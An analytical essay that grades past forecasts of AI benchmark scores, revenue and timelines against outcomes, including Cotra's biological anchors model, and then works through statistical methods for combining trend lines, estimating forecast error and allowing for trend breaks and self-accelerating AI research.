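In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. This is how they did for June 30, 2022:

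| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic.

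However, the size of the miss on MATH depended on a single day. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on June 30, the day the question closed. If it had waited until July, the best score when the question closed would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a large jump. Steinhardt had separately hired Samotsvety, a better-paid group with a strong record, and it made the same mistake. Its forecast for 2026 put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile.

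MATH was only five months old, so forecasters had no trend to extend, and assuming no change would have given 7%. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is one example, chosen after the results were known, but it would have justified a much wider interval.

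Steinhardt then forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%, which *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) places at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well as Steinhardt or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

### The 2022 tournament

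In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on mostly geopolitical questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers.

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

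The experts may have done better partly because they followed the news. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about that time. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have known of Minerva when they answered.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and on AI this made their forecasts more accurate. The experts' better record on AI could therefore come from general optimism about technology as easily as from knowledge of the subject.

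Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm. These results are less damning than they sound because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where assuming no change works well. The same assumption would have done terribly on the MATH benchmark.

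### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In August and September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems. The experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Bazir, *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*).

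OpenAI's models solved a problem of this kind in September 2026. That alone doesn't make the experts' 20% forecast wrong, but spread evenly over the period, it would have given the first year only about 4%. Other AI researchers were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that survey and scores 18 months of forecasts. Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, includes several of his own:

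| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

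Todd's own forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

"A little" is an understatement, since 18 months is three times as long as six. Company leaders also see results before the public does, an advantage that others can't copy. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, a participant in the 2022 tournament says they skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the model's release. The leaders' record may therefore reflect private information more than good judgment.

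Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points rather than odds. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score that has only risen to 4% may soon climb rapidly.

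A group that already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecast for FrontierMath as 40%, against a result of 40.7%. Their median forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%), and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62% against 82%).

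Forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of them were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implies that at least 16% were, so the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but overestimated how many of the questions were sound.

### Trend lines against people

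We can test whether extending past trends in a straight line would have produced better forecasts than these. For the questions about June 2023, we draw the line through each benchmark's first best score and its score in June 2022. MATH had risen from 7% to 50.3% in 15 months, and MMLU from 49% to 67.5% in 21 months. For revenue, we assume that growth continued at its 2024 rate for another year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts that growth at 3.2-fold.

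| Question | No change | Trend line | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 50% | 85–89% | Slightly over 70% (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 76–78% | 72.5% (Hypermind) | 86.4% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $6.4 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| AI matches superforecasters | Never | Late 2026 | 2028 to 2033 | About July 2026 |

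The ranges for MATH and MMLU come from drawing the line in percentage points or in odds.

The last row is the best test, because researchers made the projection in advance. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through past models' scores and projected parity in late 2026. In a survey the institute published in February 2026 (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026), the median superforecaster expected parity in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. AI systems had probably reached parity by July 2026.

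The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. A separate contest also suggests near parity. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the summer contest were still human.

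The revenue forecast shows that people sometimes already use the line but start it from the wrong place. Survey respondents were given a figure of $4.7 billion a year for the three companies' revenue, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Multiplying that by 3.2 gives $15 billion, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion, which raises the line to $20 billion. The remaining $10 billion of the shortfall came from faster growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in 2025.

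On MMLU, revenue and ForecastBench, the trend line beat the forecasters in the table but was still too slow. One reason is that progress sped up with reasoning models on most of the measures in Epoch AI's backtest of eight curves. A line fitted to data from before and after the change mixes the old rate of progress with the new one. For example, Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon at about one hour in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, METR's figure for the years since 2019, it would reach 3.2 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 131 days, the figure since 2023, it would reach 5.7 hours. The two human forecasts in Todd's scorecard are close to these values, so they could differ only because of the starting year chosen for the trend. Both lines were too slow for the spring of 2026, when the horizon reached 3 hours within about two months.

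MATH is the case where Steinhardt's forecast was more accurate than the trend line. Half of the evidence for the line was Minerva's jump, so extending it meant assuming that another advance of that kind would follow within a year. Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, a new step that developers could not keep repeating for the same gain. Steinhardt listed the ways scores might still improve and estimated what each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, but the true gain was 19, and he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

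FrontierMath had a similar jump in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. A line through those two points would have passed 100% by the following spring. The AI Digest forecasts also rose after o3, but by less than that line implied. The median forecast for 2025 was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before o3's release, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards.

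A year later, extending the trend line gave a forecast that was too low instead of too high. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives 52% if it is measured in percentage points, or 54% if it is measured in odds. The actual score was 94%. Todd's two corrections, using the recent trend and thinking in odds, would have moved a forecaster who started at 32% only about a third of the way to the actual score.

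### Cotra's model of 2020

The most influential long-range forecast also extended trends, but in compute rather than benchmark scores. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

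Cotra began with several guesses at the compute required. Most were based on the computation a human brain performs, and one on all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each guess a weight and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. In the rest of the model, Cotra forecast how quickly the affordable amount of "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency gain from better training methods.

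Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with later data, using an analysis by John Crox. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, despite writing before the boom in data centres. A smaller error was that the model left out how training runs would get longer. The large error was about training methods, which Cotra expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

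A simplified version of the model shows how much this number matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as was available in 2020, and effective compute grows by the same factor each year. Cotra's total of 3.6-fold growth a year implies that physical compute grew about 2.8-fold a year, and every row of the table except the last uses that 2.8-fold figure.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
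|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 1.7-fold (the study Cotra relied on) | 4.7-fold | 18.0 | 2038 |
| 3-fold (later estimate) | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 3-fold, with physical compute corrected too | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2031 |

Correcting all the growth rates brings the date forward by 9.9 years, and correcting the gain from better methods accounts for 8.5 of those years. The dates are earlier than Cotra's own because the full model uses a wide range of requirements and lets some of the growth slow down. Tom Davidson published a more elaborate version of the model in 2023. When Crox made the same corrections to that version, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

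A plain trend line would have removed 3.6 of the 8.5 years of error, as the second row of the table shows. Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Cotra lowered that rate, reasoning that progress would be slower on a task that researchers can't optimize directly. The rest of the error arose because an old image-recognition task was a poor guide to language models.

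A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer beforehand, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input to keep the date respectable. Scott Alexander, who writes the site, replied that Cotra had little freedom because there was only one usable study. The table mostly supports Alexander on this input, because even the unadjusted study gives a late date. But the reader also pointed out that Cotra later shortened the forecast through several other changes to the model, so Cotra did have freedom in other inputs.

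*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects more fundamentally that averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produces them is sound, and that counting the computation of prehistoric worms suggests this one was not. The essay adds that the model missed the arrival of reasoning models, which helped GPT-5 advance with a much smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had needed. Alexander anticipates this point and argues that the effect is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the date, but a forecaster who used the model to predict the next two years would have missed reasoning models, the main development of that period.

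Nobody can yet say how far off Cotra's date was, because transformative AI as Cotra defined it has not arrived. Alexander judges it by the dates people now expect, which are also forecasts. Estimates of the corrected input, the rate of algorithmic progress, also vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, because it includes gains made after pretraining and tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. With a 16-fold annual gain, the simplified model would give 2027 instead of 2031.

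### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

If people write benchmark questions where they expect progress, AI will look faster than it is. This could explain why scores rose quickly, but not why forecasters who knew the questions still guessed too low. A more serious problem with this record is that the misses aren't independent. Todd's scorecard covers one period in which mathematics and programming both improved rapidly, and a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have missed several questions for the same reason. Steinhardt's result for altered images shows that some abilities lag behind expectations.

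Forecasts about adoption might err the other way, as some prominent ones did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted four as missed. Those four said that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't represent forecasters in general.

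Numerical forecasts of adoption were often too low, including those for revenue and the share of work done with AI, but some were too high. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. They were most overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

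A forecaster can overestimate the overall pace of AI progress and still underestimate what customers will pay for it, as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

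Marking forecasts as right or wrong also hides how far off they were. Aidan McLau predicted with 60% confidence that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades that prediction as false. OpenAI's models solved one about nine months after the deadline, and about 28 years before the median date in the survey of AI researchers.

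## How should a forecaster turn this record into weights?

Trend lines often beat human forecasters, but a line's forecast depends on which years it is fitted to. Instead of relying on a single line, a forecaster can combine several rules, weighting each by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. The best evidence on how to set these weights comes from other technologies, where researchers have tested different rules on decades of data.

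### Rival rules on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting what a technology will cost. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's rule uses annual production instead. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a mixture of Wright and Goddard, and a mixture of Wright and Moore.

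The data covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, for 10 to 39 years each. The researchers backtested each rule from every possible starting date. Wright's law performed best, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Their fitted error curve implies that a forecast for a typical technology is off by about 9% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

The mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They blame overfitting: a formula with more adjustable constants can fit the noise in past data along with the trend. A close fit to past data is therefore no reason to give a rule more weight. An S-curve far from its ceiling would fit METR's data about as well as METR's exponential, which has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for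 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Ge and colleagues note that METR took this close fit as strong evidence of exponential growth.

Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A forecaster should therefore spend less effort on choosing a rule than on finding out how erratic AI progress is.

### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a simple trend forecast should be. The forecast starts from the latest observation and adds the average past change at each step. Its typical error, on a logarithmic scale, is

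error = K × √(t + t²/m)

where t is the number of steps ahead, m is the number of past changes used to estimate the average, and K is the usual size of a surprise in one step.

The two terms under the root have different causes. Future surprises accumulate, but partly cancel, so after t steps they add up to K√t. The estimated average change is itself off by about K/√m, and the forecast repeats this mistake at every step, which adds tK/√m. Squaring both errors, adding them and taking the root gives the formula. If K has to be estimated from the same few changes, the result must also be multiplied by √((m − 1)/(m − 3)). With m = 10, the errors are:

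| Steps ahead | Future surprises only | With the error in the slope | With K estimated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00K | 1.05K | 1.19K |
| 5 | 2.24K | 2.74K | 3.11K |

For solar panels, K is 0.15 in natural logarithms. A forecast based on ten yearly changes would therefore typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 after five years, even if K were known exactly.

The two terms are equal when t = m. Beyond that distance, the error in the slope is larger. The fast trend in AI is less than three years old, so forecasts more than about three years ahead depend mostly on whether its slope is right.

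Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years, so surprises cancel less than the formula assumes. Their proposed correction leaves the error for m = 10 at about 1.04K after one step but raises it from 2.74K to 3.56K after five.

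Two of their findings are harder to apply to AI. Forecasts improved with more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window in their main test. This favours the long-run AI trend, but the finding holds only if the slope is stable, and AI's slope has changed. Short-range forecasts were also better when they started from the latest observation rather than a fitted line. Prices are easy to measure, but the latest time horizon is usually the least certain point on the chart and can be off by a factor of two. It would be safer to start from the average of the last few record holders, adjusted for their dates.

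### Weights from errors on unseen data

A simple way to combine the rules is to weight each one in proportion to 1/E², where E is its typical error in a backtest at the relevant forecasting distance. If the rules' errors are unbiased and unrelated, these weights give the smallest expected squared error. The following example uses invented errors, measured in doublings of the time horizon.

| Distance | Error of the recent trend | Error of the long-run trend | Weights |
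|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| Three years | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.36 and 0.64 |

The weights can reverse in this way because the recent trend reflects the current pace but rests on few data points, so the forecast error from its slope grows quickly as the forecast looks further ahead. The ranking of rules for the 62 technologies also changed with how far ahead the forecast looked. Goddard's rule was the worst at short range, while the mixture of Wright's and Goddard's rules was among the worst at long range.

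AI forecasters hardly have enough data to estimate such weights. In Epoch AI's backtest, the first time-horizon forecasts date from January 2024 and the last data from April 2026, which leaves room for only two year-long tests that don't overlap. If two rules were equally good and all their errors in two such tests were independent, then about 60% of the time one would look as far ahead of the other as the recent trend does in the first row. The errors of real rules tend to be correlated, which makes such large accidental differences rarer, but the weights should still stay fairly close to equal.

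Forecasters can use a check from Epoch AI, which reran its comparison of curves with single observations, or blocks of them, removed. It kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. If removing one model changes which curve wins, forecasters should split the weight among the leading curves.

When the evidence doesn't clearly favor one rule, the rule with fewer constants deserves more weight. Nguyen and Fithian found that having fewer constants also helped in measuring time horizons. METR's original method estimates a separate slope for each model, but a version with one slope for all models predicted held-out data better on 11 of 12 measures. However, this test measured how well the formulas describe existing models, so it can't show which trend will continue.

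### Why two metrics can be less than two witnesses

Suppose two metrics both show that progress has sped up. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them halves the variance. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the pair is worth only 2/(1 + ρ) independent metrics, or about 1.1 when ρ is 0.8.

Epoch AI's mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index share benchmarks, including FrontierMath, so their errors are bound to be related. METR uses separate tasks but tests many of the same models, which developers have trained heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch's two scales could also share a flaw, because both join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. If the harder tests separate models more sharply, both lines would get steeper at the join even if progress stayed constant.

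Rival rules can also overlap. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why Moore's and Wright's laws do about equally well. When production grows at a constant rate, "a fixed percentage per year" and "a fixed percentage per doubling of production" give the same forecast. In AI, compute takes the place of production, so as long as compute grows steadily, a rule based on compute and one based on dates will be right or wrong together, and their agreement adds almost no evidence. Their forecasts differ once spending slows or a government limits training runs, and only the rule based on compute can account for the change.

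It makes sense to group the evidence by source, give each group a weight, and split that weight among the items in the group. OpenAI's record of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks would form a separate group. The 50% horizon implied by this record grew at a rate of about 5.3-fold a year, while the 80% horizon, which Naam emphasizes, grew much more slowly. This evidence is more independent, but it covers less than a year and comes from one company's estimates.

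### Combining two trends

METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by about 10 in a year, and the older one of seven months multiplies it by about 3.3. Let the recent trend have a weight of 0.7 and the older one 0.3, which is close to the first row of the invented example. The average should be taken on the logarithmic scale, where both trends are straight lines:

0.7 × 3.33 doublings + 0.3 × 1.71 doublings = 2.85 doublings

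The combined forecast is therefore about 7.2-fold growth in a year (2^2.85), with a doubling time of 4.2 months. Equal weights would give about 5.8-fold growth, so the exact weights matter less than including both trends.

Averaging the multiples directly would give 8.0 for one year and 74 for two. But 8.0-fold growth two years in a row gives 65, so these forecasts imply that progress speeds up in the second year, although it doesn't in either trend. Averaging the logarithms gives 7.2 for one year and 52, or 7.2 squared, for two.

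The result is a multiple, not a number of hours. A forecast that models will reach a horizon of, say, 200 hours by a certain date must also allow for a possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons themselves, as ErnestScribbler estimated.

### Allowing for trend breaks

The combined forecast also needs a range. Suppose the usual surprise is half a doubling per quarter, and the slope is as uncertain as one fitted to ten quarterly changes, about the length of the fast trend. The formula then gives a typical error of 0.5 × √(4 + 16/10) = 1.18 doublings after one year and 1.90 after two. An 80% range extends 1.28 times the typical error on each side of the forecast.

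This range assumes the underlying slope stays the same. METR's record covers about eight years and contains one clear break, in 2024, and possibly another in late 2025. One or two breaks in eight years suggests a yearly chance of 13% to 25%. The example uses 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for one break in eight years runs from 0.3% to about 50% a year. The 2024 break and the possible 2025 break each roughly doubled the pace of some measure of progress. A future break could also slow progress, for instance if spending on compute stopped growing, so the example assumes a break is equally likely to double the pace or halve it. The example allows at most one break, which can come at any time.

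| | Combined trend | 80% range without breaks | 80% range with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 7.2-fold | 2.5- to 21-fold | 2.4- to 24-fold |
| Two years ahead | 52-fold | 10- to 280-fold | 8- to 550-fold |

Breaks make little difference in the first year because the new slope has, on average, only about half a year to take effect. Over two years, they almost double the upper end. The lower end moves less because doubling the pace adds more doublings than halving it removes. A sudden jump equal to several years of progress, with a chance of roughly 3% a year, would hardly change an 80% range but would matter for a 98% range.

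A forecaster who estimates K from a record that includes breaks should not add this allowance in full. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, because their measured errors already included the effects of breaks. In the example, K describes only the period since 2024, so the allowance is separate.

The ranges depend heavily on K, and half a doubling per quarter may be too low a value for it. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger surprises. If K were twice as large, the one-year range without breaks would run from no progress to about 59-fold growth.

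### When AI speeds up its own development

The allowance for breaks treats them as isolated events, but if AI is speeding up AI research, one acceleration could cause the next. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

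Past data contain at most about a year of such an effect, and most of the evidence comes from one company. The nearest precedent may be computing hardware. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but transistor costs fell along a fairly steady exponential for decades. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, but that acceleration was slow compared with a doubling of the pace in a year.

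A compounding acceleration would push growth in the time horizon far beyond the ranges in the table. If the pace started at 2.85 doublings a year and itself doubled every year, the time horizon would grow about 17-fold in the first year and about 5,000-fold over two years. If a forecaster gave this scenario a 5% chance, the upper end of the two-year range would rise from 550-fold to about 1,000-fold. With a 15% chance, it would rise to about 4,000-fold. The forecaster has to set that probability by judging the mechanism, such as whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration. Backtests can't supply it, because the older data come from a period when AI did little AI research.

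A forecaster relying on new time-horizon data alone would need well over a year to tell the compounding scenario from the steady trend. After one year, the compounding scenario is ahead by about 1.3 doublings, barely more than the usual one-year error of 1.2. By the time the data could distinguish them, the two forecasts would be very far apart.
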